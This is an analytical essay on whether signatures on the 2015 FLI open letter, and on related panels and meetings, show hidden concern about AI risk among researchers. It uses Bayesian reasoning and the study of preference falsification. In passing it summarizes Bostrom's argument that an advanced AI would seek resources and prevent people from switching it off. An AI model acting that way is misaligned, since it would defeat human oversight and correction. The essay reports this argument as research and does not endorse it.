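# The 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference, its open letter and the Asilomar principles as evidence of what AI researchers believed about risk

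## What a signature can show about a researcher's beliefs

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce threats to human survival. In January 2015 it brought about 70 researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a meeting on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Within days it published an open letter recommending research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading scientists in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. A second FLI meeting, held in 2017 at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles, which also drew wide support. People who argue about AI risk still cite both events as evidence of what researchers believed.

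The letter is puzzling evidence, because in the same weeks journalists were reporting that AI researchers were not worried. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a writer asked four prominent researchers about superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. The article concluded that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The four were Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, who founded the start-up Vicarious, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. All four are listed as signatories of the letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). George and Phoenix had signed by 11 January, before the article came out, according to a notice from a Cambridge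 research center, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

Observers drew opposite lessons about what researchers believed. In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that leading researchers had warned of the risks from the beginning. He quoted Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who drafted the letter, as saying that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the issue was serious. But Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told a reporter that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us", in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

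The disagreement matters because some people who worry about AI explain the earlier dismissal of extreme risk as herding. Extreme risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If the letter freed researchers to express opinions they had long hidden, outsiders could have learned little from years of public dismissal about what informed people thought. If the signatories were only supporting some sensible research, the letter is no evidence that anyone had been hiding their views. But herding can also happen without concealment, when researchers sincerely copy each other's confidence, each assuming that someone else has checked the argument. So even if few researchers were hiding worries in 2015, their confidence may still have rested on very little thought.

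### Four explanations for one signature

A professor of machine learning might have said nothing in public about extreme risk before 2015 and then signed the letter. She may have had latent concern, a serious worry about extreme risk that she already held but had not voiced in public. Or her concern may have been new, because an argument, an event or progress in AI had changed her mind, perhaps at the meeting itself.

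She may also have signed without any worry about extreme risk. In narrow agreement, she read the text and sincerely agreed that AI systems should do what their users want and that more people should work on this. A civil engineer can likewise support research on bridge safety without seeing bridges as a threat to civilization. In shallow endorsement, she gave the text less thought and signed because a respected colleague sent her the link, signing took a minute, the other names were impressive, and refusing would have seemed rude or odd.

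More than one explanation can fit the same person, since a signatory can begin with narrow agreement and become newly concerned a year later. Two colleagues can also sign for unrelated reasons. It therefore makes sense to estimate the share of signatories each explanation fits, and a single well-documented case, in either direction, does not settle that. Researchers who had already voiced their fears fall outside all four explanations, because their signatures repeated a known view. This group includes most of the people on Alexander's list. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had written about the power of superintelligent machines in his doctoral dissertation. Such people show that some experts were worried, which was Alexander's point against the press, but not that the silent majority was.

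### How a group can hide an opinion, and how it can fake one

Concern could plausibly be widespread in a profession without its members knowing it, because people in a group can badly misread each other. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view while each believes that the others do not. A Princeton University page reproduces Miller and McFarland's 1991 definition, in which a person thinks her private feelings differ from other people's even though everyone behaves alike. For example, when a lecturer asks for questions, each confused student sees that nobody else has raised a hand, concludes that the others have understood, and keeps her own hand down. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) studied drinking among college students, many of whom believe that their peers are more comfortable with it than they are themselves. Students who took part in a discussion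 that exposed this mistake reported, some months later, drinking less than students in a comparison group. One would hope that a good conference could also change behavior by correcting such mistakes.

In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, Alexander retold a speaker's story about a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and who later learned that the professor was doing the same.

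Preference falsification, unlike pluralistic ignorance, concerns what a person says rather than what they believe about other people. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and defined it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). A dinner guest falsifies his preference when he praises a dish he dislikes. The term fits a researcher who worried about extreme risk in private and scoffed at it in public, but strictly not one who only kept quiet. Both contribute to pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues see only the scoffing or the silence. There is some evidence that researchers thought speaking up could hurt their standing. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who later signed the letter, wrote on his website that he took the idea of superhuman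 AI seriously "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles".

Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this gap between private and public views. Kuran (1989) recounts that Louis XVI had no idea the French Revolution was near, and in an interview with the magazine Persuasion Kuran remarked that nobody would be surprised by such events if people's preferences "were written on their foreheads". In his theory, how many others must speak first varies from person to person. Suppose five colleagues share a worry. One will speak whatever happens, another needs to hear one person go first, and the rest need two, three and four. The first remark then leads all five to speak. If the colleague who needed one predecessor needs two instead, only the first colleague speaks, and the department looks unworried although nobody's private view has changed.

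A respected venue could tip such a group into speaking openly. Well-known names make speaking less risky, and FLI invited no journalists to San Juan, so that researchers could talk without attribution. A public list of signatories also creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed this idea in his 1969 book *Convention*. For example, everyone in an office may know that a project has failed, yet they can all go on pretending otherwise until the manager announces it at a meeting where they see each other listening.

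The same conditions can also produce agreement that nobody quite holds. Once the most admired people in a room have applauded a position, it is the unconcerned researcher who risks disapproval by dissenting. Alexander noticed this at Asilomar, where he thought the meeting had created common knowledge of an agreement that he doubted existed. Kuran's theory allows for it as well. According to *Now out of never*, a summary on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing In It, people who join a growing movement later portray themselves as long-time members of the opposition, which encourages still more people to switch. In 2015 the pressure to conform was not overwhelming. Later in January the computer scientist Michael Littman responded to the headlines about the letter in an essay that Brown University republished, calling a machine takeover a science fiction trope that would likely never become real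 (Littman 2015).

People can also conform without any pressure. In an information cascade, which the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described in 1992, people copy earlier choices instead of using their own information, so later choices add little evidence. For example, a couple choosing between a full restaurant and an empty one might pick the full one even though a friend recommended the other. The next couple sees an even fuller room, but it may have filled up because the first two tables guessed.

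### What one signature is worth

An act is evidence of a belief to the extent that people who hold the belief are more likely to do it than people who do not. The extreme case is a costly signal, an act that someone without the belief would lose too much by doing. Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with a model of education as a signal to employers. A used-car dealer who offers a five-year guarantee sends such a signal, because a dealer who knew his cars were bad would lose money on the offer.

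Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. After an observer sees an act, the odds that the person holds a belief equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the act given the belief divided by its probability without the belief. As an illustration, using numbers nobody has measured, suppose that one researcher in five had latent concern, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and that 90% of the concerned and 60% of everybody else would sign the letter if asked.

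Odds after a signature: 1/4 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

The signature raises the estimated probability that a researcher is concerned about AI risk from 20% to 27%. For a more demanding act, such as leaving a good position to work on AI safety, we can assume that 30% of concerned researchers would do it and 3% of the others.

Odds after the costly act: 1/4 × 0.3/0.03 = 2.5, a probability of about 71%.

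Leaving a job over AI risk is much stronger evidence of concern than signing the letter, even though most concerned researchers would never leave and nearly all would sign. On these numbers, staying lowers the estimated probability that a researcher is concerned only from 20% to about 15%. Refusing to sign lowers it to about 6%, provided the researcher actually read the letter and turned it down.

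The first calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 60% of the others would have signed. If only 10% would have, one signature would raise the probability of latent concern to about 69%. A critic who calls the signatures worthless is in effect claiming that nearly anyone would have signed, which is plausible because the text was bland and did not claim that AI might destroy humanity. The others include people who had only recently become concerned, so if the Puerto Rico meeting won many converts, the 60% should be higher and a signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believed before the meeting.

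The closest thing to a measurement of signatories' beliefs is a study of a later, much more contentious letter. In March 2023 FLI called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read it all. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, explained that people weigh up such a document and sign if the overall sentiment fits. The study is a student course paper without peer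 review, and people with reservations may have been more likely to reply. Still, if people signed the 2023 letter without fearing catastrophe, others without that fear very likely signed the milder 2015 letter.

### Why thousands of signatures are not thousands of observations

A signature is evidence mainly about the person who gave it, so even thousands of signatures can be weak evidence that the signers were concerned. If 1,000 researchers sign and each has a 27% chance of latent concern, the best guess is that about 270 have it and 730 do not. With 10,000 signatures, the expected proportion would be the same.

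Signatures add up as evidence when they are independent reports on one shared fact, such as whether the field was hiding a worry. If the odds that it was start at 1 to 4 and each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, ten independent reports would raise the probability to about 94%. If nine of the ten people signed because the first one had, the ten signatures would raise it only to about 27%.

The 2015 signatures look much more like the second case. The first signatories were a small, connected group. CSER counted just over 70 on 11 January, and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, noted that dozens of the signatories had been at the Puerto Rico meeting together. People who signed later could see the names of Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and the founders of DeepMind above their own. On 15 January the entrepreneur Elon Musk promised $10 million for the kind of research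 the letter called for. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reported that about 300 research groups had applied for the money by the end of March. This doesn't prove that anyone signed for show, but it does mean that an unconcerned researcher had more reason to sign in February than in early January. If those reasons raised the share of unconcerned researchers who signed from 60% to 85%, a signature would move the estimate only from 20% to 21%.

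FLI's page lists 11,251 signatures, but nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign. At the illustrative rates, 66 of every 100 people asked would sign if a fifth of the field were concerned, and 78 of every 100 would if three-fifths were. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many people were asked. The total also includes cosmologists, philosophers and investors. Future of Life Institute (2016) describes email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its own team. These checks can remove false names but can't show why a real person signed.

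### Observations that separate the explanations

Private statements of worry from before 2015 are the most direct test of latent concern, since the other three explanations predict that there would be none. An old email or a remembered conversation counts if it shows worry about extreme risk and the person's public record from the same years does not. Such records rarely surface, and the people who publish them tend to be those whom later events have made look right. Russell said that senior colleagues were "privately thinking" the issue serious, but his remark is second-hand, names nobody, and could describe people who had worried for a month or for a decade. His other testimony points away from latent concern. He told Quanta Magazine that he put a section called "What if we do succeed?" into his 1994 textbook because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much".

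A signature shows agreement with, at most, what the text says. A researcher who signs a bland text and later declines a strong one seems to agree only with the milder claims, while any one signature from someone who signs everything reveals little. Signatures are most informative on texts that an unconcerned person would be embarrassed to sign, although the interviews about the pause letter suggest that people tolerate more embarrassment than one might think.

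Anonymous surveys let researchers admit concern without being identified. If researchers had been hiding concern, surveys from before 2015 should already show much more of it than the same people expressed in public, and the level should not jump when the letter appears. If the concern was new, it should rise over time. Strong support in public but little concern in anonymous answers would suggest narrow agreement or conformity. Surveys can mislead, however, because people choose whether to reply. Alexander raised this about a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, where researchers who took human-level AI seriously may have been more likely to respond.

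Later acts that require a sacrifice, such as changing research field, resigning or openly opposing an employer, have the high likelihood ratios of the second calculation. Applying for a safety grant does not qualify, because the money also attracts researchers who are unconcerned. Even a great sacrifice in 2016 or 2023 cannot by itself distinguish latent from new concern, because someone who became worried the year before would make it as readily as someone who had always been worried. Such an act shows that the worry is real, but only older evidence can show when it began.

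Signatories' own accounts are the easiest evidence to collect, but their value depends heavily on when they were given. Once a worry has become respectable, people gain credit by claiming they held it early, and Kuran's latecomers may even believe their own version. An explanation given within weeks of signing is better evidence than a memoir written eight years later. Admissions that could embarrass the speaker deserve extra weight, and Vardi made one when he told an interviewer that he had signed a page he mostly rejected.

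## What AI researchers said about long-term risk from 2008 to 2014

Six years before the Puerto Rico meeting, senior AI researchers spent months discussing whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. They were on a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel gave its members a respectable place to express worry about extreme risk, but most of them thought the worry was misplaced.

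### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman. He told The New York Times that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement" because people who worried about intelligent machines were getting louder (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). AAAI's published instructions for the panel included responding to fears about losing control of computers. One source of those fears was the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems so fast that they soon far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge later popularized a version of it as "the singularity".

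The panel had 25 members, including its chairs and well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. It split into three groups. David McAllester, who ran the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the group on the pace of progress and human control, and the other two covered shorter-term challenges and questions of ethics and law. After months of phone calls and emails, 19 members met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

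*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, August 2009) reported the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel's group on control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems. But the panelists also saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely each kind was. The other groups discussed future malware that might use AI to learn about its victims, legal liability for decisions made by machines, and systems that fake emotions.

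The two chairs recommended explaining to outsiders why scientists felt comfortable, but their report doesn't explain this. *Smart machines* (Campbell 2009), an article for New Scientist, gave part of the explanation. The panelists agreed unanimously that human-level AI was possible in principle, and estimated that it might arrive in anywhere from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur in the foreseeable future, because no existing project seemed likely to produce systems that could improve themselves. Horvitz and Selman also mentioned that AI scientists were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress. They contrasted this with 1975, when biologists had just become able to modify genes and had paused some of their own experiments.

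The panel was reassured largely by the slow pace of AI. A member who thought human-level AI would be very dangerous but was 300 years away could have agreed with every line of the report. Horvitz and Selman called their report interim, and a book of essays reprinted it in 2012 with a note that the final report had still not appeared.

### What McAllester said outside the panel

McAllester, who led the control group, had a much more dramatic view. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in a July 2009 blog post (Fortnow's *The Singularity*). McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought computers could outthink humans within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected two milestones. First, people would be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Then there would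 be what he called the AI chain reaction, in which a computer turns itself into a better computer, which does the same. Only after this would machines be able to do everything humans can.

McAllester expressed no fear in that conversation, at least as Fortnow told it, but in the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review he called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario". On his blog he wrote that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". He thought nobody could predict when human-level AI would come, and remembered John McCarthy, a founder of the field, putting it between five and five hundred years away. Given that uncertainty, McAllester considered it prudent to think about friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. He expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide a good test bed for such ideas. Slate Star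 Codex quoted the newspaper and the blog in 2015 without giving dates, so only the remarks to Fortnow certainly come from the months of the panel.

McAllester voiced his concern, so he is not an example of latent concern. His case shows that someone could lead the AAAI group on human control and talk freely about the singularity in the same year. However, he was a senior professor who ran an institute, and a doctoral student might have weighed the consequences of such talk differently.

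### Why no wave of support followed

AAAI did not ask the rest of the field to sign or endorse anything, so the absence of thousands of signatures in 2009 is little evidence by itself of what researchers believed. Researchers who shared McAllester's view did have chances to say so. Panel members presented their findings on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's largest meetings, and the New York Times ran a front-page story that month under a headline that made the panel sound far more worried than it was.

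Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, did object. His 2010 opinion piece, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, criticized the panel's plan to reassure the public. Hibbard later signed the 2015 letter, but he was already a known critic, so he, like McAllester, is not an example of latent concern.

People who believe that worried researchers lacked only a venue can reply that this panel was the wrong kind. Horvitz told the New York Times that technologists were "replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated with the Rapture, the belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven. A worried researcher who read this would have learned that the president of AAAI saw the singularity as something like a faith, and that eminent colleagues wanted to calm the public. In Kuran's model of revolutions, such news makes the next person less likely to speak.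 The conference program may also have mattered. According to IJCAI (2009), the six scheduled panelists included the leaders of the other two groups but not McAllester. His absence may have had an ordinary reason, such as travel, but it made the audience less likely to hear that a member of the panel disagreed.

This reply is partly convincing, but it weakens the original claim considerably. If the panel failed because its leaders were skeptical, then researchers needed not only a respectable venue but also hosts who took extreme risk seriously and famous colleagues who agreed. A meeting with those features could reveal hidden worry, but it could also persuade people who had not been worried before, or make polite people go along.

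What happened in private also weakens the reply. If half of the field's leading researchers had been secretly worried, a panel of 25 would have included about a dozen of them. After months of phone calls and a closed meeting, they would have been very unlikely to let the chairs report overall skepticism and recommend reassurance. If one in five had been worried, the panel would have included about five, and the chairs could honestly have written the same report. The panel is therefore decent evidence against a worried majority among senior researchers in 2009, but weak evidence against a worried minority. Even this depends on whether Horvitz, who chose the members, picked people typical of the field.

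Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a rare account of how the meeting affected a participant. He had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, who foresaw a technological utopia, and Bill Joy, a computer scientist who feared the new technologies, were far off. He told the New York Times that the meeting "made me want to be more outspoken", though the issue he singled out was privacy, specifically the vast amounts of data that companies and others collect on people's lives.

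Researchers also discussed long-term risk at IJCAI in Beijing in August 2013, where Stuart Russell organized a panel titled "What If We Succeed?". Bryson (2013) described it that month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. She spoke alongside Russell, Thrun, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied threats to human survival. The speakers had wondered whether anyone would come, since it was Friday afternoon and the research talks were over, but the hall was full, with a larger audience than many of the main lectures had drawn. The panel argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Bryson remembered Russell urging AI researchers to do better than the physicists had done with nuclear weapons, while Thrun was extremely optimistic.

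The full hall shows that many AI researchers were interested in the subject before 2015 and did not mind their colleagues seeing them there. It does not show how many were worried, because people also go to such panels out of curiosity or to hear a good argument. A full room is even weaker evidence of concern than a signature, because nobody in the audience had to state an opinion.

### What changed between 2012 and 2014

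The panel's comfort depended on slow progress, but progress then sped up. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, a program with many layers of simple units that learn from examples, in an annual photo-labeling competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. At the end of 2013 the London company DeepMind presented a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from the screen images and the score.

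In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on FLI's website, Selman recalled that in 2009 the general sentiment had favored careful study without urgency, and that warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed alarmist. Five years later he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers", which he attributed mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that relied on something else to tell the machine what was in front of it. Once programs could see and hear, they could use those methods. He added that the success of neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, had surprised the field. That surprise gave researchers a good reason to put less trust in their colleagues' judgment of which advances were far off.

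Russell, in slides also on FLI's site, wrote of "an industry arms race", because once a system is good enough to be useful, small improvements are worth billions. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million, according to Slate Star Codex, and the founders reportedly insisted that Google set up an ethics board for AI. This is some evidence that their concern was sincere, since they could have used that bargaining power to ask for more money. But the demand doesn't reveal a hidden worry, since at least one founder, Shane Legg, had voiced his concern years earlier.

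The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others start FLI in 2014. That spring Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article arguing that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the problem. In August Elon Musk tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

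Musk was recommending *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that came out that summer. Bostrom argued that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal. Whatever its goal, it would usually have reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. If one system pulled far ahead of everyone else, people might get no chance to correct a mistake in its goals. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book respectfully in the academic journal Futures, under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Some of these arguments were already known. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had described the same tendencies in a paper that helped to found the field of machine ethics. But researchers who had never come across his work could now find the case in a long book from a university press.

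New concern is a serious alternative to latent concern, since either would explain why many researchers signed the letter in January 2015. The technology, the money, the arguments and the famous advocates had all changed since 2009, along with the venue, so the contrast between the AAAI panel and Puerto Rico is not good evidence that researchers had already been worried. The two explanations differ on when the worry began. Selman, who co-chaired the panel and contributed to the letter, placed the shift after 2009 and attributed it mainly to progress in AI.

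Selman's statement that more researchers now saw human-level AI as approaching is only about timing, though, and he added that they had no consensus on what to do about it. He did not himself count superintelligence as a big worry in 2015. Horvitz's view had also changed only a little. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for a long-running program at Stanford University, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as one of 18 suggested topics and asked whether such outcomes were possible at all. He no longer called them unlikely, but he wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and worried that fear might slow useful research.

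Some researchers don't fit either explanation well. In 2009 a researcher could think that human-level AI would be dangerous but centuries away, and so not worry about it. If her estimate later shrank to a few decades, she would become worried without changing her mind about the danger. She might then say sincerely that she had always thought AI was dangerous, and a listener would assume that her concern had been latent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this kind of change after programs had mastered the game of Go. He wrote that his views on AI risk had evolved because ten years earlier it had been far from obvious that methods such as deep learning would work so well.

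Eight of the AAAI panel's 25 members are listed among the prominent signatories of the 2015 letter on the Future of Life Institute's page. They include both chairs, Mitchell, and Tom Dietterich, who had told New Scientist that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries". All eight could have signed without changing their minds, because the panel had already favored research on verifying how AI systems behave, and the letter describes the panel as an earlier project with similar aims.

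### How strong was the stigma?

If AI researchers were worried about long-term risk but didn't say so, the usual explanation is stigma. Some of the evidence for stigma comes from later recollections. In 2015 Alexander recalled that, when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, most people told him to come back when anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". He was paraphrasing eight years later, and he was not an AI researcher risking his reputation among colleagues. The anecdote about the postdoctoral researcher who hid his safety work from his professor became public in 2017, second-hand. Selman's remark that warnings had seemed alarmist is also a recollection, but it agrees with what the panel published in 2009.

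The evidence from the time is more reliable, and it mostly records ridicule. Horvitz made his comparison with the Rapture to a newspaper in July 2009. In their report that August, he and Selman attributed fears about AI to lay people, futurists and science fiction. Fortnow thought the New York Times article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story", and rejected the singularity because he believed that humans think in ways computers never can. One of his readers disagreed, comparing him to nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. According to Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), Legg ended a talk in London that autumn with a frightening vision of the early 2020s. He gave it to about 50 people at a meeting of transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, not at an AI conference such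 as IJCAI.

Much of this mockery targeted a set of ideas that included Kurzweil's promises of longer lives and great wealth. A researcher could avoid most of it by calling the problem verification, as the AAAI panel did. The mockery gave worried researchers a reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't show how many there were, because sincere skeptics also laugh at ideas they find silly. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman dismissed the worry more calmly. He expected human intelligence to consist of many layers that are hard to get right, so that the last years before machines matched it would be "pretty boring". He gave a reason that others could dispute, and it is close to what he wrote in public in 2015, so there is no sign that he was hiding a private fear.

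The best first-hand evidence that a researcher felt the stigma himself is the web page of Andrew Davison, the robot vision professor who felt he was going out on a limb. Alexander quotes the page without a date, but Davison wrote it by May 2015 and described his own situation in the present tense. He had taken the singularity seriously since 2006. He was "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp", but he promised to state facts and offer few opinions, since it was hard even to begin thinking about the consequences. Davison comes closer to latent concern than anyone else on record from these years, although he published his hints under his own name, and a researcher more afraid to speak would have left no such page.

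## The Puerto Rico conference, 2 to 5 January 2015

A researcher who shared Davison's fear of going out on a limb could have talked much more freely in San Juan than at an ordinary conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), FLI kept the press away and promised that nobody would share a participant's talk or remarks without permission. It called this the Chatham House rule, although the usual rule lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't reveal who said it. Popular Science reported that FLI had planned the meeting for at least six months without alerting the media, and that the organizers would not provide a complete list of attendees even afterwards.

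These conditions helped the meeting draw out unspoken concern, but many of the people behind it thought the danger was real and had a long weekend to persuade the other attendees.

### The organizers

The San Juan meeting was the first conference held by FLI, which was less than a year old. In April 2014, 33 people had met at Max Tegmark's home to discuss threats to human survival from technology and decided to found an institute with no paid staff, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article. Jaan Tallinn, CSER and FLI itself funded and helped organize the conference, so all its funders already wanted more work on extreme risk.

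The scientific organizing committee was more mixed, with nine of its 11 members coming from AI. They included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel, were also members. A new institute run by volunteers could hardly have attracted senior researchers without such well-known members.

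Committee members were not necessarily very alarmed about AI. Horvitz said on the radio program Science Friday in April 2015 that people shouldn't "march ahead in a carefree manner", but that he was "largely optimistic" about what AI would do for humanity. FLI published his remarks in Galef (2015), *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*, as evidence of how much the experts agreed. Horvitz may not have gone to San Juan, since neither he nor Norvig appears in FLI's booklet of participants or in the caption of the group photograph.

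### One afternoon on superintelligence

The organizers chose four themes: economics, the route to human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Each theme had an overview talk on Saturday morning and later a three-hour session of short talks and discussion. The economics session was about how to benefit from AI without damaging the job market. The law session was about who should pay when autonomous systems go wrong. The program's example was self-driving cars that halve the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States but bring their makers 16,000 lawsuits instead of thanks.

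The session on superintelligence, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", ran from four to seven on Sunday afternoon. The organizers had asked that morning's speakers, who discussed when human-level AI would arrive, to leave questions about machines' goals and ethics until then. Nick Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke. The panelists included Legg, Vernor Vinge, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that studies how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. Seven of these eight had already worked, written or campaigned on the idea that machines might far surpass people, and the eighth, Selman, had co-chaired the panel that doubted it, so any researcher who had kept such worries private was probably in the audience.

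Attendance is very weak evidence that anyone feared superintelligence, since a computer scientist interested in driverless cars or unemployment also had good reasons to come. Attending also required little sacrifice, because it meant a January weekend in the Caribbean with more than two hours on each of the two full days for "free play" and group discussions on the beach.

The organizers were also trying to find common ground rather than measure how worried people were. In a passage of his 2017 book *Life 3.0* quoted by the study guide SuperSummary, Tegmark said he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research projects they could start right away. This was a sensible way to run a meeting of people who disagreed, but it makes agreement at the end, including support for the open letter that circulated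 there, poor evidence of what anyone feared. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 30% can both want better methods for verifying software.

Russell described one such project, on inverse reinforcement learning, to Quanta Magazine two months later. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward, while in the inverse version it watches someone's behavior and works out what that person is trying to achieve. A household robot might see its owner get up, grind some brown beans and look happy after drinking the result, and conclude that people value coffee in the morning. Russell wanted this because the argument for concern he found most convincing was that a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal will pursue that goal anyway. He gave the example of a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat.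 A researcher can work on this problem without believing that robots will ever threaten humanity.

### Who was in the room

The Future of Life Institute's booklet *The Future of AI* (2015) contains 77 short biographies. Judging by these, 26 people did research in AI or led its technical development, 22 studied extreme risk or had a role in an organization concerned with it (mainly FLI, CSER, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute), and the other 29 did neither. The 29 included economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors, Musk, and Google's general counsel. Some cases are debatable, and deciding them differently would change each total by a few people. Richard Mallah led AI research at a software company but also belonged to FLI, so he is among the 22. Suleyman and Scott Phoenix co-founded AI companies, but their biographies describe business careers, so they are among the 29.

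The attendance is slightly uncertain. The photograph's caption names 79 people, seven of whom have no biography in the booklet, and five people with biographies are missing from the caption.

The attendees were therefore very unlike the AI field as a whole. There were almost as many people who worked on extreme risk as AI researchers, whereas in the field AI researchers outnumbered them many times over. Eleven of the 77 attendees worked at Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, four of the best-known figures in machine learning, appear in neither the booklet nor the caption.

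Few of those present could have been the experts in the latent concern story, who worried about AI risk but kept silent. Of the 26 AI researchers, Russell, Legg and Bill Hibbard had already voiced their concerns, Shanahan had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*, and four others were graduate students. That leaves 18 established researchers who could fit the description.

Attendance was also by invitation. A researcher's page at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) lists the meeting under "invited participant". Organizers tend to invite people they expect to be interested, and people who find a subject silly tend to decline. Suppose, for illustration, that one established AI researcher in ten was privately worried, and that worried researchers were four times as likely as unworried ones to be invited and accept.

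Share of worried researchers in the room: (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.31.

On these numbers, five or six of the 18 would have been worried, compared with about two if the organizers had invited researchers at random. A participant who assumed that the room resembled the field would have overestimated the share of worried researchers threefold.

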